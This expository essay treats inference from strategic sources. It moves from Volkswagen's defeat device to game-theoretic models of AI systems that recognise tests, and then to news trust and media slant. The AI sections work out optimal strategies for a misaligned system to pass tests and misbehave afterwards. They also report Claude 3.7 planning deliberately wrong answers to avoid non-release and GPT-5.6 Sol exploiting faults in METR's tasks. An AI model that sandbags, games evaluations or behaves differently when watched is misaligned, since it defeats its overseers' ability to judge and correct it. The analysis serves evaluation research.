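American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published sequence of speeds. When Volkswagen's software detected the sequence, it kept emissions of nitrogen oxides, which harm health, within the legal limit. In ordinary driving it reduced the emission controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. A clean car and a dirty car with this software would both pass the laboratory test, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of 1 and could not help a regulator tell them apart.

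The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired West Virginia University to test diesel cars on American roads. The council wanted to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible, according to slides from the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019). The researchers found the discrepancy without looking for fraud. The award for the project was only about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

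Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, measured the emissions of three diesel cars with portable instruments while driving them over five Californian routes. Two of the cars also went through the official test at a state laboratory. In that test they emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, well below the limit of about 0.043. On the road, the first emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the second 5 to 20 times. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) identifies both as Volkswagens. The third car stayed at or below the limit except on hilly rural roads, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

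Cars can emit more on the road than in the laboratory without any cheating, because hills and traffic raise emissions. But the road tests started with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions, and the gap was still very large. Daniel Carder, one of the researchers, commented on such gaps after a later study, in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017). He said road emissions three or four times the laboratory figure would not surprise him, but he thought a factor of 20 indicated a different control strategy.

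Regulators took more than a year to find the cause of the discrepancy. Volkswagen's employees offered them false explanations and software "fixes". The regulators ran more tests, asked more specific questions and threatened not to certify the 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed his superiors and told California's regulator that software in some cars treated emissions differently in the laboratory. Volkswagen formally admitted this two weeks later. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reported that the EPA's first public notice covered about 482,000 cars. The company later admitted that its larger diesel engines had such software too.

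The maker was the strategist in this case, and the software only carried out a rule that people had chosen. Supervisors had concluded that they could not build a diesel engine that met the American limits and also attracted enough buyers. When engineers objected to the software in 2006, a supervisor told them to go ahead and not get caught. In 2012, parts began to fail in some cars, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving them in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They revised the rule to make road mode the default, so that a car switched to test mode only when the software detected a test.

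### A thousand tests

An AI system might work out that it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to examine what a test could reveal in that case. In the paper's example, a company has built a coding assistant that may be misaligned, meaning it has aims its developers do not want. A misaligned assistant prefers to write code with security holes once people are using it. The company believes there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned. It runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant for 10,000 uses only if it finds no harmful output.

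The simplest analysis assumes that a misaligned system produces harmful output at a fixed rate of 1 per cent. Its chance of a clean record is then

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000043,

or about 1 in 23,000. An aligned system always passes, so even odds of misalignment become odds of 1 to 23,000. Kovařík and colleagues give the figure as less than 1 in 20,000.

Now suppose that a misaligned system chooses its behaviour and can recognise every test. It behaves well in all 1,000 tests and does as it likes afterwards. Aligned and misaligned systems are both certain to pass, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even.

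If it cannot tell tests from real use, it has to choose one rate of harmful output, p, for both. It must also be unable to remember whether its testing is over. Suppose it gains 1 from each harmful output in use, and nothing from a harmless one or from being kept off the market. Its expected gain is the chance of passing multiplied by the number of harmful outputs afterwards:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p.

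A higher p means more harm after release but a smaller chance of release. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − p = 1,000p, so the best rate is 1/1,001, or about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the system passes with probability (1,000/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If it passes, it produces 10,000/1,001, or about 10, harmful outputs.

| Misaligned system | Chance of a clean record | Chance of misalignment after a clean record | Harmful outputs if released |
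|---|---|---|---|
| Errs at a fixed 1% | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% | up to 10,000 |
| Cannot recognise tests | 37% | 27% | 10 |

In the last row, a clean record is fairly weak evidence of alignment, but the tests still prevent nearly all the harm, mostly by deterrence. A company that ran ten times as many tests would catch the same 63 per cent of misaligned systems, but each one it missed would produce about one harmful output instead of ten.

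These results are sensitive to what the system gains from harmless use. Let u be the value of a harmless output after release, compared with 1 for a harmful one. The best rate is then

p = 1 − 1,000 ÷ [1,001 × (1 − u)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If u is 0.001, the system never misbehaves, because staying in use is worth more to it than the occasional harmful output. If u is −0.001, it misbehaves 0.2 per cent of the time, passes 14 per cent of the time and then causes about 20 harmful outputs. Nobody could measure an AI system's preferences that finely, so the figure of 37 per cent is an illustration and not a forecast.

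The game also assumes that the company recognises every harmful output and that an aligned system never produces one. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a misaligned system could restrict itself to harm the company would miss or take for an honest mistake. An aligned system that made an honest mistake in one of every 1,000 tests on average would pass 37 per cent of the time, the same rate as a misaligned system that could not recognise tests, so a clean record would be no evidence for either.

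### When more tests add nothing

Kovařík and colleagues consider a system that recognises some tests but not others, a case they take from earlier work by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen. Most inputs give the system no clue about whether it is being tested, but some could occur only in a test and others only in real use. A misaligned system behaves well when it is sure it is being tested and misbehaves when it is sure it is in real use. When it has no clue, its best choice depends on how common each kind of clue is.

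Suppose that tests never reveal that they are tests, but one in 100 of a system's 10,000 real uses reveals that it is real. If the system misbehaves only in those uses, it passes every test and still produces 100 harmful outputs. It could also misbehave at some small rate p when it can't tell whether it is being tested. That would add 9,900p harmful outputs in use, but it would lower the system's chance of passing 1,000 tests by about 1,000p. Since failing would forfeit the 100 harmful outputs, the expected loss is about 100,000p, which is more than the gain. With n tests, the loss is about 100np, so the system stops taking the risk once there are 99 tests.

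| Tests | Misaligned systems that pass | Harmful outputs if released |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 909 |
| 50 | 61% | 196 |
| 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100 |

Up to 99 tests, each additional test reduces the harm, although the company catches fewer systems. After that, more tests change nothing. A company that judged its systems by their failure rate would see scores improve steadily until they were perfect, by which point every misaligned system would be getting through. With 1,000 tests, this happens if even one real use in 1,001 is unmistakably real.

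The reverse problem arises when most tests are recognisable but real use is not. If 999 tests in 1,000 are recognisable, an input without a clue is probably real. A misaligned system's best strategy is then to misbehave on nearly all such inputs, as Volkswagen's revised software did when driving did not look like a test. The system still has a 37 per cent chance of passing all 1,000 tests, but afterwards almost every output is harmful. The 1,000 tests are worth about as much as one realistic test. More tests of the same kind would help here, because some of them would be realistic.

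### What models recognise and what they say

Current language models can often tell a test from ordinary use when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, showed them to 12 models, and asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about where each record came from. They scored each model by the chance that it judged a randomly chosen test to be more test-like than a randomly chosen real record, with ties counting half. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

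The measurement is sensitive to both the questions and the models used. The same questions worked well for some models and poorly for others, so Li and colleagues chose a set for each. The real records also came from several models, and every judge found those written by one version of Anthropic's Claude the most natural. The scores should not have depended on which model wrote a record, but this accounted for about 11 per cent of their variation.

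A low score would be less reassuring than it sounds. If one real use in 100 were unmistakable and every other input were uninformative, a model would score just 0.505, but a misaligned system with exactly that ability passes all 1,000 tests in the game above. An average over all inputs doesn't show how often a model can be certain, and a system waiting for a safe opportunity relies on those cases.

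Whether models think about testing when nobody asks is a separate question, and the answers vary widely. Li and colleagues relay several findings from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, and from outside evaluators:

- In tests by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs designed to detect scheming.
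- Models that do not write out their reasoning mentioned it less than 1 per cent of the time.
- Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 described a rise from 20 to 80 per cent over the course of training.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internal activity researchers can inspect. They derived a pattern of that activity from pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. In every model, the pattern distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations with a score above 0.7 at the best layer. But when the models answered 1,000 questions from a test of honesty, three times each, between 94 and 99.8 per cent of their answers contained no sign that the model had recognised the test. The strength of the pattern hardly predicted which answers contained such a sign.

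A model's silence about being tested is therefore weak evidence that it has not recognised the test. This does not show that these models were concealing anything, because test questions differ in style from everyday chat, and a model may detect the difference without drawing any conclusion from it. Heidari and colleagues found a weaker form of the distinction in two models that had been trained only to predict text, not yet to answer people.

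The best evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from experiments that alter the model's internal activity directly. When Heidari and colleagues strengthened the pattern associated with testing in models, their output more often mentioned being tested. Li and colleagues cite three other groups, one of them at Anthropic, that changed models' safety-related behaviour by strengthening or suppressing such patterns. This shows that recognition can affect behaviour, though an artificial change may have effects that ordinary recognition lacks.

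Individual cases show that the effect can go in either direction. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce Claude 3.7's reasoning in a test where it had read that a high biology score would prevent its release. It planned to give some wrong answers, then suspected that the real test was of its ethics and answered correctly. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have learned little about what the model would do when it did not suspect a test. Heidari and colleagues describe another case, from a 2026 Anthropic document, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

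### One model, three estimates

A test of ability seems safer to rely on than a test of good behaviour, because a system that recognises the test can perform below its ability but should not be able to perform above it. Success would be like a verifiable message, which the source can withhold but not falsify. Kovařík and colleagues accept that such tests can still establish a minimum level of ability. That minimum is reliable only if the system cannot score points by cheating.

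METR (2026), an independent evaluator, ran into this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model often exploited faults in the test or broke the rules of a task instead of solving it. METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

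| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The first rule amounts to assuming that the model could not have solved any of the tasks on which it cheated, and the third that it could have solved them all. Leaving those attempts out would be harmless if cheating were unrelated to a task's difficulty or the model's ability, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR also says that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

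To judge the model's ability, METR relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI is also an interested source. It had the right to review the post before publication and could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

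METR found the model's visible misconduct partly reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer faults, because such a model might have learned to hide them. This reasoning is correct as far as it goes, but a clean record is still good news overall, because it also raises the chance that the model has no serious faults. Suppose that a new model has a 20 per cent chance of having no serious faults, a 70 per cent chance of having visible ones and a 10 per cent chance of having hidden ones. If monitoring finds nothing, the chance of hidden faults rises from 10 to 33 per cent, but the chance of no serious faults rises from 20 to 67 per cent.

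### Aims or learned patterns

One can object that this analysis credits AI systems with objectives they may not have. A language model learns patterns from text and from training that rewards some answers over others. It may write differently in a test because tests look different from ordinary use, without any plan for what to do after release. If so, it could be a mistake to model it as a calculating opponent.

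Kovařík and colleagues reply that, for their argument to apply, a system only has to behave as if it were reasoning strategically, as Volkswagen's cars did. It does not need consciousness, desires or real understanding. Selection can produce such behaviour without any planning. Some weeds have evolved to look like the crops they grow among, because farmers pulled up the ones that looked different. In one computer experiment, researchers tried to breed slow-copying digital organisms by testing how fast they copied themselves. The organisms evolved to copy slowly in the tests and quickly the rest of the time. A simulated robot hand, trained on human approval, learned to look as though it was grasping an object.

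The reply refutes the idea that only a mind can defeat a test. It gives less support to the claim that an AI system will behave like the misaligned system in the game, because something would have to favour both passing the test and doing harm afterwards. In the cases of the car, the weed and the digital organism, something favoured both. Volkswagen profited from cars that passed and then ran with weaker controls. A weed that survived the farmer spread its seeds, and an organism that copied quickly between tests left more descendants. The robot hand was rewarded only for impressing its judges. Training an AI system and discarding versions that fail will favour versions that pass, but it is less clear what would favour harm in use. Kovařík and colleagues mention ways in which training might produce unwanted aims, and this half of the argument depends on those.

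Saying that a system behaves "as if" it had certain preferences is also too loose to justify the numbers. Almost any behaviour is the best strategy for some set of preferences, and in the game a change of 0.001 in one preference separates a harmless system from a harmful one. The best strategy can also be difficult to work out. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that no efficient method is known for general versions of such problems, and that a leading commercial program solved only tiny examples. A system that follows learned patterns might fall far short of the best strategy. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment, but the model still cheated openly enough for METR to notice, which a careful strategist who cared only about what happened after release would have avoided.

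Kovařík and colleagues could answer that a company can have reason to worry without being convinced. Suppose that 90 per cent of misaligned systems have a fixed 1 per cent chance of erring on each test, and the other 10 per cent recognise every test and behave well in it. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance of misalignment is 9 per cent, compared with 0.004 per cent if no system could recognise tests. Even if only 1 per cent of misaligned systems were strategic in this way, the chance would be about 1 per cent, and nearly all of it would come from them, because the tests would have ruled out almost all the others.

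This is a reason to take strategic behaviour seriously, but the conclusion depends on a share that the tests cannot reveal. Kovařík and colleagues want evaluators to assume that a system might adjust its behaviour unless there is compelling evidence that it cannot and that nothing in its development would make it act as if it could. They also concede that their models are simple illustrations and warn against reading too much into them. Evidence from actual use would help to estimate the share, as it did with the cars. But the engineers in California could measure nitrogen oxides directly, whereas a security hole in a program may look like an ordinary mistake.

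## A news source whose aims are unknown

A reader of the news often doesn't know what an outlet wants, whereas regulators knew what Volkswagen wanted and the bank in the first section knew that every applicant wanted a loan. The outlet may want to inform her, win her vote or just hold her attention, and she has to use the same reports to judge both the outlet and the events it describes.

### One report and two conclusions

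Suppose a reader thinks that an outlet is honest with probability τ. An honest outlet sends message m in state s with probability h(m | s), and any other outlet follows a rule of its own, g(m | s). For her, the reporting rule is the mixture

r(m | s) = τ × h(m | s) + (1 − τ) × g(m | s),

which goes into Bayes' formula as usual. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, interpret τ as her trust in the source.

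The message changes her trust as well. Let H be the overall probability that an honest outlet would send it, averaged over the states, and let G be the same probability for the other kind. Her trust becomes

τH ÷ [τH + (1 − τ)G],

so it rises only if the message was more likely to come from an honest outlet.

For example, a reader thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a city's tap water contains a dangerous chemical, and then an outlet reports that it does. An honest outlet would report the chemical with probability 0.9 if it was there and 0.01 if it was not. A strategic outlet would report it either way, because alarm attracts readers.

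If she trusts the outlet completely, the likelihood ratio is 90 and her belief rises to 48 per cent. If her trust is 80 per cent, the probability of the report is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92 if the chemical is there and 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.208 if it is not. The ratio is then 4.4, and her belief rises to only 4 per cent. An honest outlet would publish this report 1.9 per cent of the time and a strategic one always would, so her trust in the outlet falls from 80 to 7 per cent.

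| Trust before the report | Belief in the danger after it | Trust after it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 48% | 100% |
| 99% | 31% | 65% |
| 95% | 13% | 26% |
| 80% | 4% | 7% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% |

Even slight doubt about a source matters a great deal when the claim is surprising. Suppose an honest outlet were ten times less likely to report the chemical in either state, with probabilities of 0.09 and 0.001. The likelihood ratio would still be 90, and a completely trusting reader would still end up at 48 per cent. A reader with 80 per cent trust would end up at only 1.4 per cent, because such a rare report more probably comes from a strategic outlet. Noor and Yang give the example of a text message asking for money, which suggests trouble if it comes from a relative but a scam if it comes from an acquaintance, who would hardly ever ask.

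Noor and Yang prove that this sensitivity to rarity distinguishes limited trust from complete trust. Someone who shows it but otherwise satisfies their conditions for Bayesian updating behaves exactly as if she were using a mixture like the one above. So a person who discounts startling evidence may be reasoning well about a source she doubts. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95 per cent of participants behaved as though they were not completely confident in how their information was produced.

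The theorem requires the alternative rule g to stay the same when the source claims to follow a different honest rule. A source can violate that condition if it changes how it lies depending on which rule it claims to follow.

### Two readers and two trusted outlets

Readers with different beliefs can come to trust different outlets after seeing the same reports. Suppose outlet A says a series of unrelated policies worked, and outlet B says they all failed. An honest outlet is right 90 per cent of the time, and a careless one reports at random. Ann and Ben both start out 80 per cent sure that each outlet is honest, but Ann thinks each policy had an 80 per cent chance of working, and Ben thinks 20 per cent. Nobody finds out which policies worked.

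| Policies on which the outlets disagreed | Ann's trust in A | Ann's trust in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 79% | 53% |
| 3 | 90% | 9% |
| 5 | 96% | 1% |

Ben's figures are the same with the outlets swapped. If the outlets then disagree about a sixth policy, and both readers start at even odds on it, Ann will put the chance that it worked at 88 per cent and Ben will put it at 12 per cent. Each has updated correctly, but they can't both have started with accurate beliefs about the first five policies.

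The result also depends on what they think a bad outlet does. If Ann had considered that A might praise every policy, its record would have lowered her trust in it, because by her own estimates an honest outlet would praise five policies in a row only 22 per cent of the time.

Noor and Yang find a similar pattern in their model. When a reader suspects an honest source of following a rule less accurate than its actual reporting, she discounts the reports that contradict her, so her average belief moves further towards what she already strongly believed. They credit Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro with noticing in 2006 a link between distrust and confirmation bias.

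Limited trust does not explain every kind of polarisation. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, people who read conflicting evidence about whether capital punishment deters crime became surer of their original views. Noor and Yang show that differences in prior beliefs cannot produce this effect if readers share the same suspicions about how the evidence arose. After the first disagreement above, for instance, Ann still thinks the policy had an 80 per cent chance of working. Opposing readers must also have different theories of how sources mislead to become surer from mixed evidence.

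### Outlets that want to seem accurate

If readers judge outlets by what they already believe, an outlet that wants a reputation for accuracy has a reason to tell them what they expect. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) modelled this incentive, assuming that readers do not know whether an outlet is of high or low quality.

Suppose that excellent outlets always know the truth and report it, while ordinary ones have evidence that is right 90 per cent of the time. Readers think the two kinds are equally common, and they are 80 per cent sure that a minister is innocent of some charge. If ordinary outlets report their evidence honestly, readers who see "innocent" raise their estimate of the chance that the outlet is excellent from 50 to 52 per cent, and readers who see "guilty" lower it to 43 per cent. An ordinary outlet with evidence of guilt thinks the minister is 69 per cent likely to be guilty,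 but readers would be more likely to think the outlet excellent if it reported that he was innocent.

If the truth never comes out, ordinary outlets in equilibrium suppress 23 per cent of their evidence of guilt. They report "innocent" 80 per cent of the time, as excellent outlets do, so neither report affects their reputation. A reader who understands this should give more weight to a report that goes against the audience's expectations. "Guilty" has a likelihood ratio of 22 in favour of guilt, while "innocent" has a ratio of only 6.25 in favour of innocence. Both ratios would be 19 if every outlet were honest.

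The slant disappears if readers learn the truth often enough, because they then know that an outlet that wrongly reported "innocent" is not excellent. With these numbers, an outlet does best by reporting honestly if readers learn the truth at least 30 per cent of the time. Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise concluded that outlets slant less when readers are likely to get independent evidence.

Gentzkow and Shapiro's later study of American newspapers, *What Drives Media Slant?*, found that slant follows reader demand. They counted phrases that politicians of one party favoured, such as "personal accounts" for a plan to privatise part of the state pension, and compared each newspaper's slant with political donations in the areas it served (Marginal Revolution, *Is "media bias" just good business?*, 2006). The student newspaper Chicago Maroon reported that papers with a Republican slant sold better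 where more people were registered Republicans, and that readers' preferences mattered more than owners' politics.

This fits the reputation model, but it would also fit a simpler one in which readers like having their views confirmed and do not care whether the paper is accurate. The models' predictions differ when facts become easy to check, because an outlet that slants to seem accurate should then slant less, while one that slants to please its readers need not.

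### Can a reader analyse partisan news?

In the forum argument about partisan news mentioned in the second section, a reader in Ann's position faces two camps that each contain some reliable sources, but she doesn't know how many. If she accepts one camp's view of the world, she will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable. Working out when to switch views can then take more computation than anyone could do.

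One critic replied that the argument adds little to our understanding of news if it only restates the known difficulty of updating large networks of beliefs. The post's author answered that updates can be approximated well when no belief gets close to 0 or 1, but that two mutually exclusive world views push beliefs to those extremes. This fits the case of Ann, whose trust in B fell to 1 per cent after five disagreements.

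But the computation becomes hard only when there are many outlets and many policies. With 20 outlets, there are about a million combinations of honest and careless ones. If they cover only five policies, the reader can instead consider the 32 combinations of policies that worked and failed, because the outlets' reports are independent once she fixes which policies worked.

Another critic made the stronger objection that readers can check coverage against the proposed law, court ruling or scientific paper it describes. Facts that emerge later also provide a check, as they did for reporting before the Iraq war.

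Such checks help because they do not depend on the reader's politics. When the truth about a policy comes out, an accurate report multiplies the odds that the outlet is honest by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and a wrong one multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Ann and Ben would apply the same factors. If they learned that A had been right about four of the five policies, both would put their trust in A at 89 per cent and in B at 1 per cent.

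Distrust takes longer to undo if the facts come out only for other policies. After the five disagreements, two proven errors would lower Ben's trust in B to just below one half, but A would need nine proven successes to raise his trust in it above one half.

The critics therefore have the better case about news that someone can check, though checking takes time and most readers will do little of it. Checking also cannot show what an outlet left out, and even ordinary citizens often select facts this way. In an experiment in Ndiaye's *Who Should Know What and Why?* (2026), American adults were about 8 percentage points more likely to share verified immigration statistics that suited their politics.

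### Learning a source's rule from its record

A reader who knows nothing about a source's aims can still keep a record of what it said and what turned out to be true. Sood and Best (2025), in *Frequentist Persuasion*, study receivers who rely only on such a record. The source privately chooses a reporting rule and keeps to it. The receiver sees a sample of past messages, each paired with the true state, estimates what each message means and acts on her estimate.

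With a long enough record, the reader learns the source's rule almost exactly, and the source does as well as if it had announced the rule. This is bad for the reader in cases like the prosecutor's in the section on drug trials, where the evidence did not improve the judge's verdicts.

With a short record, the prosecutor's rule would often fail. Only half of the people it incriminates are guilty, so by chance the guilty share in the judge's sample will be below the half she requires about as often as above it. When it is below, she will acquit. The prosecutor therefore has to make his evidence more reliable to leave a margin for error.

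In a simplified version of the model, 30 of every 100 defendants are again guilty. The judge knows whether the defendants were guilty in a fixed number of past cases where the prosecutor's test pointed to guilt. If most of them were, she convicts the people the test incriminates. The last column compares her verdicts with those of a judge who acquits everyone.

| Past cases she has seen | Guilty share of those he incriminates | Convictions per 100 defendants | Extra correct verdicts per 100 |
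|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 34 | 17 |
| 25 | 64% | 43 | 12 |
| 101 | 59% | 49 | 9 |
| Unlimited | 50% | 60 | 0 |

For any fixed rule, the receiver would prefer to see more cases. But the prosecutor chooses his rule knowing how many she has seen, and a longer record lets him reduce his margin. Sood and Best find that in many problems like this one, the receiver does best with a limited record.

Short records do not always produce more information. Sood and Best also show that a source may stop distinguishing a rare state from a common one, even if the source and receiver have the same aims, because the receiver has seen too few examples of the rare state to learn a separate message for it.

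Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, reach a related conclusion about safety alerts. They bound how much a source loses when the receiver has to learn its rule from experience. If all the signals are equally common and equally easy to act on, the bound is proportional to

√(number of signals ÷ number of past rounds),

so doubling the signals requires twice as long a record to keep the same bound. In their simulated example, a planner who allows for this uses fewer alerts and makes the best response to each one clearer.

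### A faker who protects his record

These models assume that the source never changes its rule. *A model of fake data in data-driven analysis* (Li and Whinston, 2020) lets the source change it at every moment. A receiver relies on a stream of data, such as product reviews, to which a faker may add fake items. She gains 1 from relying on each genuine item and loses L from relying on each fake one. The faker decides how many items to add, knowing that adding more will make her more suspicious.

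Let q be her probability that there is a faker, who would add a fake items a day to b genuine ones. If there is no faker, she expects the same total, all genuine. She should use the stream as long as

q < (a + b) ÷ [(1 + L) × a].

Suppose there are nine genuine items a day and L is 19. Her software flags 80 per cent of fake items and 20 per cent of genuine ones, and she starts with a suspicion of 5 per cent. The table gives approximate averages for a faker who always sends the same number, assuming she knows what that number would be.

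| Fake items a day | Suspicion at which she drops the source | Days until then | Fake items she has relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 28 | 28 |
| 3 | 20% | 2 | 6 |

A greedier faker achieves less because the receiver notices him sooner and has less reason to tolerate him. Li and Whinston find that the faker's best strategy is therefore to hold back, much as Garbo sent the Germans true reports to keep their trust.

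One recommendation is to judge a source by its whole history instead of sorting its items into true and false. No detector can classify every item correctly, and a story may be factually accurate but slanted. Discarding suspicious items also biases what is left. If fake reviews tend to be negative, for example, a buyer who ignores every negative review will think too well of the product.

In the numerical examples, it matters most that the receiver starts with some suspicion. Bayes' formula multiplies her prior odds of a faker by the likelihood ratio of the evidence, so odds that start at zero stay at zero whatever she sees.

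### What suspicion costs

Suspicion also has drawbacks. In autumn 2022, researchers ran survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips for spotting unreliable news, or news coverage of misinformation. They then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two false ones on a four-point scale.

In the United States, five of the six kinds of post lowered belief in the false claims, by 0.14 to 0.37 points. But four of the six kinds also lowered belief in the true claims, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. In Poland, fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by 0.21 to 0.29 points, while four kinds of post lowered belief in the true claims by 0.13 to 0.16 points. None of the effects in Hong Kong was statistically significant.

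The researchers worry that people see far more true news than false, so a small drop in belief in true news may do more harm than a larger drop in belief in false news does good. An American fact-check that named the politician responsible lowered belief in false claims by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11. If a one-point drop matters equally in both cases, the fact-check does more good than harm only for people whose news is at least 23 per cent false.

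A little extra doubt about a true story may do far less damage than a false belief about a vaccine. In the American follow-up a week later, all the effects had disappeared, including the harmful ones. Some interventions also helped people tell true claims from false ones. In the United States, both kinds of fact-check did so, but the other posts did not. One kind of news coverage made Polish participants worse at telling them apart.

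The mixture model may explain why general warnings do poorly. A warning that many sources are unreliable lowers τ, and a reader with a lower τ should change her beliefs less in response to any report, true or false. To tell true reports from false ones, she needs information about which sources or claims to doubt. Believing true news less after a general warning can therefore be reasonable, but it is a mistake if the warning makes her overestimate how common unreliable sources are.

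An audience's suspicion can also change what sources reveal. In *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying* (Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues, 2017), participants played pirates hiding treasure from an explorer. The explorer had four maps, one of them genuine, and the pirate had to give a true hint that could be helpful, misleading or uninformative. In an analysis of 76 adults from one experiment, pirates gave fewer misleading hints and more uninformative ones when they knew that the explorer expected a hint from an opponent instead of a teammate.

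Suspicion thus protected the explorer from being misled but also deprived her of evidence. A wary explorer could have used some of the misleading hints, because they ruled out one or two of the false maps. Ransom and colleagues found no such effect in an earlier experiment that varied how many of a six-person crew were deceivers. They suggest that senders may track suspicion only when it is obvious.

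The tap-water example can show how much a reader loses by treating an honest source as an opponent. Suppose the outlet covers 1,000 possible dangers, of which ten are real, and that taking precautions uses 1 unit of effort and saves 5 if the danger is real. Precautions are then worthwhile if the chance of danger is at least 20 per cent. An honest outlet will report nine of the real dangers and about ten false ones, so a reader who trusts it gains about 26 units. A reader who starts from 80 per cent trust at every report never puts the chance of danger above 4 per cent, and so takes no precautions and gains nothing.

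A reader who believes every report from the strategic outlet loses 950, so caution makes sense at first, and she should act on a report only if her trust is above 97 per cent. An honest outlet will stay silent about the first danger 98 per cent of the time, while the strategic outlet will always report it. If the outlet is honest, a reader who keeps track of its record will therefore usually find out almost at once, before she has lost anything by doubting it.

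A more careful strategic outlet might report only 5 per cent of dangers, chosen at random, so silence would no longer prove honesty. The reader could still learn from whether its reports turned out to be true. Each true report would multiply the odds that the outlet is honest by 18, and each false one would divide them by 5. This works only if she starts by giving honesty some chance, since a reader who is certain that every outlet is an opponent will stay certain whatever its record.
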